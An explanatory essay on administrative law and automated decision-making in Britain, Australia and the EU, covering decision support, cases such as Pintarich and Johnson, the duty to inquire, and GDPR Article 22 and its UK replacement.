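# Human responsibility and discretion in administrative decisions supported by automated systems

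## What an automated system does in an official decision

An administrative decision is a decision by a public body, under a legal power, about a particular person's rights, benefits or duties. Examples include granting a pension, refusing a visa and cancelling a licence. Many of these decisions now involve software. At least 23 Australian government agencies have statutory authority to automate decisions, in fields including social services, migration and aged care, according to OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a review by the country's information commissioner. In the United Kingdom, a register kept by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making by 2025, according to Nuffield Foundation's *Public law litigation in the automated state*. The real number is probably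 higher, because the register lists only the tools that outsiders have managed to find out about.

The law usually still names a human official as the decision-maker. Decision support is an arrangement in which software sorts, scores, recommends or drafts while an official formally decides. Full automation means a decision takes effect without an official considering the case.

### The path of a benefit claim

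People who claim a benefit from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most state benefits in Great Britain, fill in an application with details of their income, housing and household. The department can then compare their answers with records from elsewhere, which officials call data matching. For instance, the earnings on the form might differ from those an employer reported to the tax authority. A mismatch is only a reason to check further, because the claimant may have left something out, or the other record may be old or belong to someone else.

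Next, software may score the claim, estimating how likely something such as fraud is, or calculate an amount by applying a formula to the facts. *Good decision-making*, an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel, describes a DWP model that gives each request for an advance payment a risk score and passes those above a threshold to staff. An official considers the file and decides, and the department notifies the claimant of the decision.

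A claimant who disagrees with a decision must normally first ask the agency to review it. In Britain this is called mandatory reconsideration. According to the government's guide, *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)*, claimants can ask for it if they think the office made an error or missed important evidence, or if they simply want the decision looked at again. It is free, and the usual time limit is one month. If the review doesn't change the decision, the claimant has about another month to appeal to the Social Security and Child Support Tribunal, which is independent of government. A judge there hears both sides.

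A claimant can appeal to the Upper Tribunal only with permission, and only if the first tribunal's decision was wrong for a legal reason. *Appeal a benefit decision* gives the example of a tribunal that failed to give proper reasons. According to CPAG, a charity that advises on welfare rights, the last stages are the Court of Appeal or, in Scotland, the Court of Session, and occasionally judicial review for people who have no right of appeal.

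In Australia, a tribunal that reviews the merits of a decision takes the official's place and makes the "correct or preferable decision" (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Learning from merits review*). The British benefits tribunal works in much the same way. Judicial review is narrower. Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains in the lecture *AI and Public Law* (2025) that the court typically does not review the merits. It examines whether the procedure was fair, whether the decision was within the legal limits of the power and whether it fell outside the range of reasonable responses. A claimant can therefore lose in court over a decision that a tribunal would have changed.

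Similarly, Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal can review most rejected claims for payments from Centrelink, the social security service, but only after a review officer or subject expert inside Centrelink has looked at the case, according to the tribunal's *We can review a range of decisions made by Services Australia*.

### Five roles for software

Software can sort cases, recommend an outcome, calculate an amount, draft text for an official, or make the decision alone. One system often does several of these things. *The new machinery of government* (2021), a report by the NSW Ombudsman, the watchdog for public bodies in New South Wales, distinguishes rule-based systems from machine learning. In a rule-based system, programmers write instructions of the form "if x, then do y". A machine-learning system finds patterns in past cases and uses those patterns to make predictions about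 new ones. People still choose the past cases and set the objective.

Some systems sort cases, selecting which ones an official examines or in what order. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to sort requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age on low incomes. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's public records of algorithmic tools. The model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. DWP also sends employees a control group of other requests and withholds the risk score, so they do not know whether the model produced a referral. The model was about three times as effective as a random sample at identifying fraud risk.

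Officials judge only the cases that the software refers to them. DWP states that a human makes all payment decisions, yet in the same entry it compares the delay on flagged requests with requests "approved automatically". These statements seem to conflict, and they suggest that at least some unflagged advances are paid without an official considering them. In New South Wales, software similarly discards traffic camera images that show no apparent phone use at the wheel, and an authorised officer checks the rest before any penalty notice goes out.

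**Recommending.** The software proposes an outcome, and the official accepts or overrides it. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) use the example of American unemployment insurance, where an adjudicator must mainly decide whether the claimant earned enough to qualify and whether they lost the job through no fault of their own. A system could produce a preliminary answer to both questions, but the adjudicator would still have to check the evidence, apply state law and make the decision.

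**Calculating.** Legislation sets the rate of many benefits by formula, and software applies such formulas quickly. The official instead handles the inputs and watches for cases that the formula does not fit. Somebody also has to check that the program contains the right formula. Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments, used average fortnightly income in place of what people had earned in each fortnight. It raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people (Carney, 2026, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*). Nobody checked the individual debts before they went out, so Robodebt is also an example of full automation.

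Software can also summarise or translate documents, or write a first draft of the reasons for a decision. Summaries are attractive in planning, where a typical application for a housing development runs to 4,000 pages, according to a ministerial statement that Sales quotes. An official who receives a summary must still make the decision, and must be satisfied that the summary omits nothing important. Draft reasons need similar care, because the official who signs them adopts them as the actual grounds of the decision.

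Under **full automation**, no official considers the case before the decision takes effect. Officials approve the rules beforehand, monitor the results and deal with challenges. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, advises that any law authorising such decisions should name a position, such as the head of the department, with ultimate responsibility for them.

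Martin and colleagues place uses of automated systems on a spectrum by how much they probably influence the outcome, with text recognition near one end and full automation at the other. They argue that safeguards should grow with the software's autonomy, since heavy procedure for a tool that only digitises forms would slow claims down without protecting anyone. Any such scale is weakest in the middle, where a summary or a fraud flag may in practice determine the outcome of one case and have no effect on the next.

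### Fixed rules and standards

How much of a decision software can properly take over depends a good deal on the legal test. Some tests are fixed rules. To get the Australian Age Pension, for example, a person must be 67 or older and must also meet residence rules and an income and assets test, according to Services Australia's *Support when you're 67 years or older* (2026). A program can check the age requirement by comparing the person's date of birth with today's date. An official has no power to treat a claimant of 66 as 67, even out of sympathy. People may still dispute the birth date on file, but once that is settled, there is only one correct answer on age.

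A standard, by contrast, requires judgment. Australian job seekers who miss a compulsory appointment may face a penalty unless they had a reasonable excuse. Services Australia's *Assessing reasonable excuse for non-compliance with mutual obligation requirements* instructs staff to consider whether the reason was foreseeable or within the person's control, and whether it directly affected their ability to comply. Under the same instructions, an excuse is reasonable if an employer, or an ordinary member of the community, would accept it for missing work. If a job seeker stayed at home with a sick child, an official might have to decide whether a neighbour could have helped or whether she could have phoned ahead. No database field can settle those questions, and two careful officials might answer them differently.

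Standards that call for judgment often contain fixed rules. For participants in some Australian employment programs, drug or alcohol dependence can count as an excuse only once unless the person agrees to treatment where it is available. Software could check that condition. British officials apply a similar test for excuses, "good reason". Under DWP's *ADM Chapter K2*, they are expected to weigh all the facts, circumstances and evidence and decide on the balance of probabilities, which software could not do so easily.

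An official has discretion when the law lets them choose between lawful outcomes or judge how a standard applies. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide cites statutes in which an official "may" act, and phrases such as "fit and proper person". The facts alone do not determine the result in such cases, because the official decides how much weight to give each one. Software can still help, for example by setting out the relevant factors or requiring the official to record reasons. An Australian advisory council cited in the guide takes the view that systems that make the decision themselves generally suit only matters without discretion.

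From 2022, Australian law required officials to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling income support for missed obligations. Parliament had replaced a fixed rule with a judgement by officials, but the automated system kept applying the old rule and cancelling payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* records that 964 people lost their income support without the required consideration. The department paused these cancellations in July 2024.

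### Why agencies automate

The most obvious reason to automate is volume. In February 2025, 24.0 million people in Great Britain were drawing a pension or benefit, 3.8 million more than six years earlier, according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions Overview 2024-25* (2025). Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, processed 468.5 million claims in 2023-24, including health and child support claims. It had more than 600 automated processes in October 2024, according to its *Automation and AI Strategy 2025-27* (2025). The agency states in its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* that it does not use AI to process claims, so much of this automation is presumably rule-based.

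Cost is almost as important a reason to automate. Carney names efficiency and restraint on public spending as a key driver, and a 2019 review of the Australian public service found that its staff spent about 40% of their time on highly automatable tasks. Speed affects both claimants and budgets. Martin and colleagues report that American states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic, but less than 60% when applications surged in 2020.

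One argument for automating decisions is that a program treats identical inputs identically, while no official can check a decision against every earlier one. Human decision-making is also poor in some places. Martin and colleagues note that nearly half of the refusals in the American food assistance program in 2022 were incorrect or lacked proper notice. But a program also repeats its mistakes, and the NSW Ombudsman warns that a coding error will produce wrong outcomes on a much greater scale than would otherwise be possible.

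### An invented agency and three measures

A hypothetical benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year. Its software recommends a grant or a refusal on every claim, and an official formally decides each one, so the software is decision support. The software recommends 31,000 refusals. Officials change 1,000 of these to grants and issue the other 30,000. They never change a recommended grant to a refusal.

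| Recommendation in the invented agency | Grants issued | Refusals issued | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 69,000 | 0 | 69,000 |
| Refusal | 1,000 | 30,000 | 31,000 |
| All claims | 70,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |

The 1,000 overrides amount to about 3.2% of the recommended refusals and 1% of all claims. These counts alone don't show whether overrides are rare because the software is accurate or because officials seldom look closely at its recommendations.

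A consequential decision is one with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. In the invented agency, these are the refusals, of which there are 30,000 a year. Three measures are meant to show whether people remain in control of such decisions and whether the decisions are sound. The documented review share is the proportion of consequential decisions that have a record of human review. The audit failure rate is the proportion of audited items that fail a stated standard. The appeal overturn rate is the proportion of decided appeals that change the outcome in the person's favour.

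## Whose decision it is in law, and the duty to use discretion

### From the statute to the official

A statute usually gives a power to the holder of a named office. Australian tax law, for instance, lets the Commissioner of Taxation remit (cancel) the interest on unpaid tax. No commissioner could read every request, so the power has to pass to other people.

One way an office-holder can pass on a power is delegation, which means formally authorising someone else to use it. The chain of authority in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) was typical. The Commissioner had delegated the power to remit interest to the office of Deputy Commissioner, and Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, had authority to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. Celantano believed that he could remit no more than $75,000, the maximum an internal policy set for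 officers of his rank, but his legal authority had no monetary limit. Software that stopped him at $75,000 would have treated the policy maximum as a legal limit.

British ministers rarely need to delegate formally. During the Second World War a senior official requisitioned a factory from Carltona, a food company, under a power that belonged to the Commissioners of Works. The company objected that the people named in the law had never considered the matter. In 1943 the Court of Appeal ruled that ministers have too many functions to perform in person, and that an official's decision is legally the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for it. This rule, known as the Carltona principle, does not apply to local councils, which have no ministers and delegate under statute, or where Parliament meant one particular person to decide. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's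 convictions for trying to escape from prison in the 1970s, because a junior minister had made a detention order that the Secretary of State should have considered personally.

Sales warns that public bodies cannot assume that the Carltona principle covers an automated system, or that a power to delegate to a person permits "delegation" to software. Legislators mostly had only people in mind. Courts treat an Act as "always speaking", so they may read old words generously enough to cover new technology. But the Carltona principle depends on a chain of people who are each accountable to the next, and a program cannot be held accountable. The problem is smaller with decision support, because an official still uses the power. Once officials stop considering individual cases, the agency has to ask whether it has the legal power to decide in this way.

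### When a statute lets a computer decide

Parliament can grant that power. A deeming clause treats one thing in law as if it were another, and Australian statutes often use such clauses to treat a computer's output as an official's decision. The Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, under the head's control, and treats each result as the head's own decision. In the Federal Court of Australia case, Justice Kerr cited a similar clause in the law on business names. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 similarly lets a computer make benefits decisions that would otherwise fall to the Secretary of State, provided that an officer is responsible for the computer's operation.

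A deeming clause settles who made the decision, so the person affected has something to appeal against and an office-holder has to defend it. The clause does not settle whether the decision was lawful. When the Australian program cancelled job seekers' income support under an outdated rule, attributing its output to an official did not mean that the official had given the consideration the new law required.

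Deeming is also harder to apply where the power depends on somebody's judgment. The Commissioner can remit interest on late tax only if "satisfied", for example, that special circumstances make it fair and reasonable to do so. A deeming clause can attribute the result to the Commissioner, but it is less clear that it can attribute a state of satisfaction that nobody reached. It is probably safer to confine these clauses to decisions made under fixed rules.

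### The Pintarich letter

Joseph Pintarich filed several years of tax returns late. By November 2014 he owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, of which roughly $335,000 was interest, and his accountant asked the office to remit all the interest. Celantano, a tax officer, took on the request and spoke to Pintarich by telephone in early December. According to his note, the office required full payment of the tax "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". He asked for the terms in writing so that he could take them to his bank.

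Celantano entered some details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter, in the Deputy Commissioner's name, in which the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. The letter described this as a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano did not read it before it went out, and he could not later explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. The bank lent Pintarich money in reliance on the letter, and he paid on time. In May 2015 the office refused to remit most of the interest and demanded a further $344,604.90. It later told him that it had issued the letter in error, and in 2016 it agreed to a partial remission.

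Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power in December 2014 and could not use it again. Both sides accepted that he would win if the office had made a decision to remit at that time.

The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with Pintarich that the letter, on its natural reading, was an agreement to take the lump sum in full settlement. But they held that a decision to remit requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. They took this test from an earlier judgment by Justice Finn, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), a commentary on the case, explains. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, because he thought he lacked the authority, and nobody else had considered it. Pintarich therefore lost, because no decision had been made.

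The majority accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such mismatches would be rare and that an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect its real conclusion. They refused to let Pintarich argue instead that the letter bound the office as a contract or a promise, because he raised those arguments only on appeal and they might have required further evidence.

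Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that a decision usually involves a mental process, but thought that this might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past" as agencies automate. He thought a court should ask whether the official's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority, the request was his to deal with, and he meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. He argued that if agencies could disown such letters by pointing to an official's private thoughts, people could not safely rely on anything they received. He added that the bank might have lent money it would otherwise have kept.

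The table applies both lines of reasoning to notices beyond the facts of the case.

| Situation | Majority's approach | Kerr's approach |
|---|---|---|
| An official decides to refuse, but a template fault produces a letter announcing a grant | No grant | A grant, unless the agency can lawfully correct it |
| A program issues a refusal with no official involved and no deeming clause | Probably no decision | Probably a decision, though perhaps an unlawful one |
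| A program issues a refusal under a deeming clause | A decision, because the statute makes it one | The same |
| An official clicks "accept" without considering the file | Doubtful | A decision, open to challenge |

Suppose a template fault at the invented agency causes 200 of its 30,000 refusals to go out as letters announcing a grant. Under the majority's approach, the 200 people gain nothing from the letters, because an official had concluded that each claim should fail. Under Kerr's approach, they have a grant. That could be expensive, but Kerr pointed to separate procedures for correcting mistakes, and to Australian authority that a body may sometimes remake a decision that contains a serious legal error.

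The majority's approach can hurt agencies too. If a refusal made without a mental process is not a decision, then nobody has refused the claim, and an automated demand for money may have no legal basis. A recipient might also have nothing to appeal against. However, the majority accepted that their test might not suit every issue, and distinguished earlier cases about whether a review body had jurisdiction.

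Kerr's approach seems better suited to bulk notices, because recipients can read the letter but cannot know what the official was thinking. But the majority's view prevailed, and it gives Australian agencies a strong reason to obtain an express clause before they automate.

### Duties on an official who adopts a recommendation

The law also regulates how an official decides. Suppose an official in the invented agency opens one of the 31,000 files with a recommended refusal, and the law leaves her some discretion in the case. She is free to agree with the software, but how she comes to agree matters.

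An official fetters her discretion if she applies a fixed rule without considering the individual case. The leading British authority, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), is fairly permissive about rules. The ministry gave grants for equipment but refused them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen, which had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, lost its case. The House of Lords held that a department with many applications could have a policy, even one precise enough to call a rule, as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An official would breach this duty if she refused everyone above a risk threshold and would not read a letter explaining why a particular score was misleading.

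In the invented agency, officials override 1,000 recommended refusals a year, which is some evidence that they do not treat the software as binding. But officials owe the duty to use discretion in each case, so pointing to those overrides would be a poor response to a claimant whose own letter nobody had read.

An official acts under dictation when they let somebody else make the decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig for minerals on farmland because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect decided the case. An official may take advice, including from software, as long as the official still makes the decision. Sales suggests that using an automated system could be lawful where the official can show that their oversight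 was more than token, that they had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that they considered all the relevant data. An official who accepts a refusal only because the system recommended it would fail this test. If a private supplier chose the threshold, the claimant could also argue that a company with no statutory authority had made the decision.

The official must also consider whatever the statute makes relevant, expressly or by implication, and ignore what it makes irrelevant. She may choose whether to consider anything else. A recommendation can lead her to overlook relevant facts that the system never had, such as a doctor's letter in the file. She can also make an error by using an output for a purpose it was not meant to serve. DWP's model for benefit advances only selects requests for checking, so an official who treated a referral as proof that the claimant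 had lied would probably be relying on an irrelevant matter.

Drawing on work by the legal scholar Marion Oswald, Sales proposes that courts examine how the official assessed the system itself. They would ask whether she considered the justification for linking its inputs to the purpose of the decision, how accurate it was in live use, what it left out, and how uncertain the causal link was between the inputs and the prediction. A benefits officer with a queue of files could hardly answer the last of these without help, so courts will have to accept a less complete assessment unless the agency gives her the information.

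### The duty to inquire

An official must also find out enough before deciding. The duty takes its name from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1977). A newly elected council had dropped its predecessor's plan to end selective grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out the plan, saying the council was acting unreasonably. The House of Lords ruled the order unlawful. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it correctly.

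The standard is not especially demanding. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*, a review of the authorities, explains that *Tameside* forms part of the case law on rationality. The official therefore normally decides how far to inquire, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable official could have stopped there. An official who adopts a recommended refusal would be in breach if, for example, the recommendation rested on an obvious conflict between two wage records and she did not try to resolve it.

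A harder case is the official who has read the whole file but knows nothing about the software. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that the duty to inquire covers what the official knew about the system. The argument begins from a gap in British data protection law. Since February 2026, that law has given people specific safeguards when a significant decision rests solely on automated processing, but not when a person was meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. The ordinary duty to inquire applies in both situations.

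This view has considerable merit, because a recommendation is a piece of evidence, and an official can't weigh it without knowing something about where it came from. Suppose that one in ten of the refusals recommended in the invented agency was wrong when the claimant had irregular earnings. An official who knew this from test results would look harder at the wage records in such cases. If she didn't know because nobody had tested the system or told her the result, it would be hard to say that she took reasonable steps to inform herself.

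Sales similarly suggests that a duty modelled on *Tameside* could require agencies to examine the risk of bias in a system they choose to use. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain the source or quality of its key inputs. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) concludes that there had been no adequate assessment of how the tools affected the quality of asylum decisions, or of how far the tools discriminated. The opinion reaches these conclusions under the government's own ethical principles for AI, but a court applying *Tameside* might well ask the same questions.

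The main difficulty with Huq's argument is deciding who has to know about the system. A caseworker can't audit a statistical model, and a rule that required it would make every decision based on one unlawful. It seems more realistic to expect the agency to investigate the system before using it and to tell officials about its main weaknesses. How much the agency must investigate and tell them should depend on what is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent immigration detention case which suggests that the Home Secretary sometimes has a heavier duty of inquiry than lawyers had thought. If that is right, an official who relied on a risk score to detain someone would need to know more about it than one who used a score to put files in order.

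### Reasons and automation bias

English law imposes no general duty to give reasons. A statute may require them, and courts will usually imply a duty where a decision resembles a judge's or where fairness calls for one. When there is a duty, the reasons given must be the real ones. In *Doody*, a case about prisoners serving life sentences, the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to show "how his mind is working". "The system recommended refusal" would not meet that standard, because it does not explain why the official agreed. An official who signs computer-generated reasons may be in a worse position if they include grounds she never considered.

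Courts are also reluctant to accept new reasons that an official gives after a decision is challenged. Sales would allow some flexibility for automated systems that cannot readily give reasons when a decision is made, at least where the agency gave none at the time. But courts should look carefully at later explanations, especially if the responsible official cannot say why the system reached its result.

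Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking the evidence, is not itself a ground of judicial review. In law, bias usually means that the decision-maker has a stake in the outcome, although some judges have defined it more widely, as any factor that could prevent an objective judgment. A claimant could argue that automation bias meets this wider definition, but it is probably easier to use automation bias to explain how an official breached another duty, for example by acting under dictation or failing to inquire.

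The *Tobosaru* case, about the Crown Prosecution Service's reliance on AI-generated text, suggests how the duty to use discretion might apply when officials use automated systems. The law firm Irwin Mitchell's commentary on the case, *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk*, says some conclusions had no clear link to the evidence. This created a risk that prosecutors had adopted a generated account instead of constructing their own. The firm names automation bias as the practical danger, but the legal issue was whether the decision-making met ordinary public law standards.

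Proof is the main obstacle. Experiments can show that officials in general lean towards a system's advice, but a claimant has to show what went wrong in one decision, and judicial review seldom involves cross-examination. Public authorities have a duty of candour, which requires them to explain the relevant facts, even those unhelpful to them. In cases about automated systems, Sales would apply this duty before proceedings start. Where there are signs of a systemic fault, the authority might also have to explain how its system works.

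British judges have had few chances to develop this area of law. According to Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, a legal blog post, more than five years passed between the *Bridges* case of 2020, on police use of facial recognition, and the next judgment on AI in public decisions, *Thompson and Carlo* (2026).

### A rigid calculation in court

The rules on fettering and dictation apply only when the official has a choice. If legislation sets a fixed rule and a computer applies it, the claimant has to challenge the rule itself, as four single mothers did in the Court of Appeal in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020).

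Universal Credit falls as wages rise. A computer works out each award from the wages the claimant received in a monthly assessment period, which runs from the date of the original claim. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, had assessment periods that began on the last day of each month, which was also her normal payday. When that day fell on a weekend or bank holiday, her employer paid her early. The computer then counted two months' wages in one period and none in the next.

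This did not even out over the year. Claimants with children can keep some of their earnings, the work allowance, before their benefit starts to fall, but they lost that allowance in any period with no wages. In 2018 each loss was £192 for claimants in Johnson's position, and people with her pattern of paydays and assessment periods lost the allowance four times that year. Johnson's awards ranged from about £480 to more than £900. The problem may have affected 85,000 claimants, and another of the women, Claire Woods, turned down a promotion because of it.

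The lower court had interpreted the regulations as allowing the department to adjust the figures when wages fell in the wrong period. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lady Justice Rose accepted that the regulations were meant to let a computer perform the calculation without an officer's evaluation, and that a court could consider this purpose when interpreting them. The government therefore won on what the regulations meant.

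The department lost on the ground of rationality. Its witnesses said that an automated solution would mean rebuilding the calculator at a cost of at least £7.35 million, and that correcting a single case by hand would take about an hour and a half. Rose did not accept that programmers could not make the system recognise such a predictable pattern. She observed that the department had amended the regulations many times before without "fatally upsetting the computer", and concluded that no reasonable minister would have refused to solve this very specific problem.

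The irrational act was the refusal to add an exception to the regulations. The computer had calculated the awards as the regulations required, so correcting the code alone would not have been enough. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, instead attributes the problem to the design of the computer system, and the rule and the software were certainly built to suit each other. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, a later appeal about the ruling's legal effect, a judge set aside four Universal Credit decisions from 2020 as unlawful.

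*Johnson* has not opened the way to many similar challenges. Lord Justice Underhill, who agreed with Rose, stressed that the decision depended on the circumstances of the case and that a workable benefits system may need rules that produce very hard results for some people. In *Pantellerisco* (2021), the claimant worked enough hours to escape a cap on her benefits, but her employer paid her every four weeks. In eleven months out of twelve, 28 days' pay fell short of the monthly threshold, and she lost almost £500 a month. The High Court followed the reasoning in *Johnson* and found this irrational, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Underhill wrote that courts cannot hold such schemes to a "standard of perfection" and should generally show great respect for government choices on social policy.

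### How far rules may structure discretion

Rules and software arguably improve discretion by reducing the whim that partly drives people's decisions, even if they don't notice it. The law also protects consistency up to a point. According to Sales, the UK Supreme Court has held that in some circumstances people have a right to have their applications decided under the agency's own policy. An official who ignores a recommendation that correctly applies the policy may therefore also act unlawfully, unless there is a good reason to depart from it.

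However, an authority may not pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases, and the Supreme Court regards equal treatment as generally desirable but not as a free-standing legal principle. Sales also doubts that AI is currently well suited to applying standards such as "of good character" or "danger to the community". Where a statute gives a person discretion, the rule against fettering may mean that an agency can use AI only as an aid, for instance to flag cases for an official to examine.

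In practice, courts look at how an agency treats exceptions. The agency may start from a policy, a score or a draft and expect officials to follow it in ordinary cases, but an unusual case must be able to reach an official who will consider it and can change the result. If legislation fixes the rule, officials need not be free to depart from it, and a court will step in only in an extreme case such as *Johnson*.

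One weakness of this approach is that it relies heavily on people to speak up. British Oxygen was a large company that knew which rule stood in its way and could argue for an exception. A benefit claimant may not know what the software left out, or even that the agency used software. An agency could listen carefully to every objection, and so stay within the law, but still miss most of the cases that deserved different treatment.

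## Laws that require a human in the decision

The rules on fettering, dictation and inquiry govern how an official decides. Whether an agency needs an official at all depends mostly on legislation, which varies between governments. Some laws apply when no human took part in the decision. Others depend on whether the decision calls for discretion, or on how much harm it could do. These conditions also determine which systems each law does not cover.

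### The European restriction

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, so Article 22 is relevant to much of a benefits agency's work. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea behind Article 22 to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone.

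An agency may still automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if EU or national law authorises it. Public bodies usually need such a law, because a claimant who depends on the money can hardly consent freely. The law must contain suitable protections. Where an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

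Most of the difficulty lies in interpreting the word "solely" in Article 22. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities advised that human involvement must be meaningful, so a decision still falls under the article if the reviewer approves every score. They also read the article as a prohibition, which means an agency can breach it even if nobody has complained.

Regulators do enforce Article 22 of the GDPR. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for breaching it and the GDPR's rules on informing people. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. Persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Xinhua's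 *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber has appealed. A benefits agency that automatically suspended payments because of a fraud flag would be doing something similar, although it might have a statute to rely on.

### When a score is the decision

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having one body calculate a score and another formally decide. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a loan applicant, and the lender then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision.

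The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the law, because the lender took the formal decision but could not explain the score, while SCHUFA could explain it but would have had no duty to do so under the rules on automated decisions.

The ruling could well affect public bodies that buy or share risk scores, and it may also apply to recommendations. In the invented agency, officials accept 30,000 of the 31,000 recommended refusals, or 96.8%. The German court that referred the *SCHUFA* case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, and a claimant could argue that the agency's pattern is similar. But the agency could answer that its officials examine each file and agree with the software because it is usually right. It is uncertain how far the ruling extends to scores an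 agency produces for its own staff.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommends a presumption of automation wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation would then have to treat the system as if it operated autonomously and arrange oversight to match. The paper offers this as good practice, not as legal interpretation, but the presumption fits the reasoning in *SCHUFA* quite well.

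People also need to know how a score works before they can challenge it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. According to Rijo, an organisation that claims a trade secret must submit that claim to the competent authority or court, rather than simply refuse to answer.

### Britain's permission with safeguards

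Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by software alone, but they must tell people about such decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

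The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. This may mean that a human considers a benefit claim only after it has been refused, and only if the claimant asks.

The law remains stricter for decisions that use sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity. An organisation can automate these only with explicit consent, or where a contract or legislation provides a basis and there is also a substantial public interest. Disability claims contain a lot of health data, so this restriction should matter to the Department for Work and Pensions. The department could probably rely on the Social Security Act 1998, which lets a computer make benefits decisions, but it would still have to meet the public interest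 condition.

The type of data used in a decision is a doubtful guide to whether the decision needs a person. Summers (2025) objects in *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* that a decision can help or harm someone whatever category of data it used. A family that loses housing support because of a faulty wage record may suffer as much as someone who loses a disability payment, yet the stricter rule would protect only the second claimant.

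Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement". The legislation does little to define this phrase. The parallel rules for the police, in the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), use the same words and require the decision-maker to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. They also let ministers specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement. Police forces can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as national security if they reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

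### The regulator's draft guidance

On 31 March 2026 the regulator published a draft interpretation of the new test. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limitations, and have the authority to change the outcome. The review must take place before the organisation applies the decision to the person, and it must cover every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked decisions without any human involvement. The system's designers do not count as human involvement, and neither does a clerk who only enters the data. Under the draft, organisations should also keep a record of how the human took part.

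One passage in the draft treats systems as making a decision when they evaluate personal information, but not when they apply a simple rule a human has already set. Its example of a simple rule is a shop accepting some payment cards and rejecting others. This distinction could cause problems for public bodies. Read literally, it means that software that refused a pension to a claimant of 66 would not be making a decision, and the claimant would have none of the safeguards. The wage calculation in *Johnson* might fall outside the rules for the same reason.

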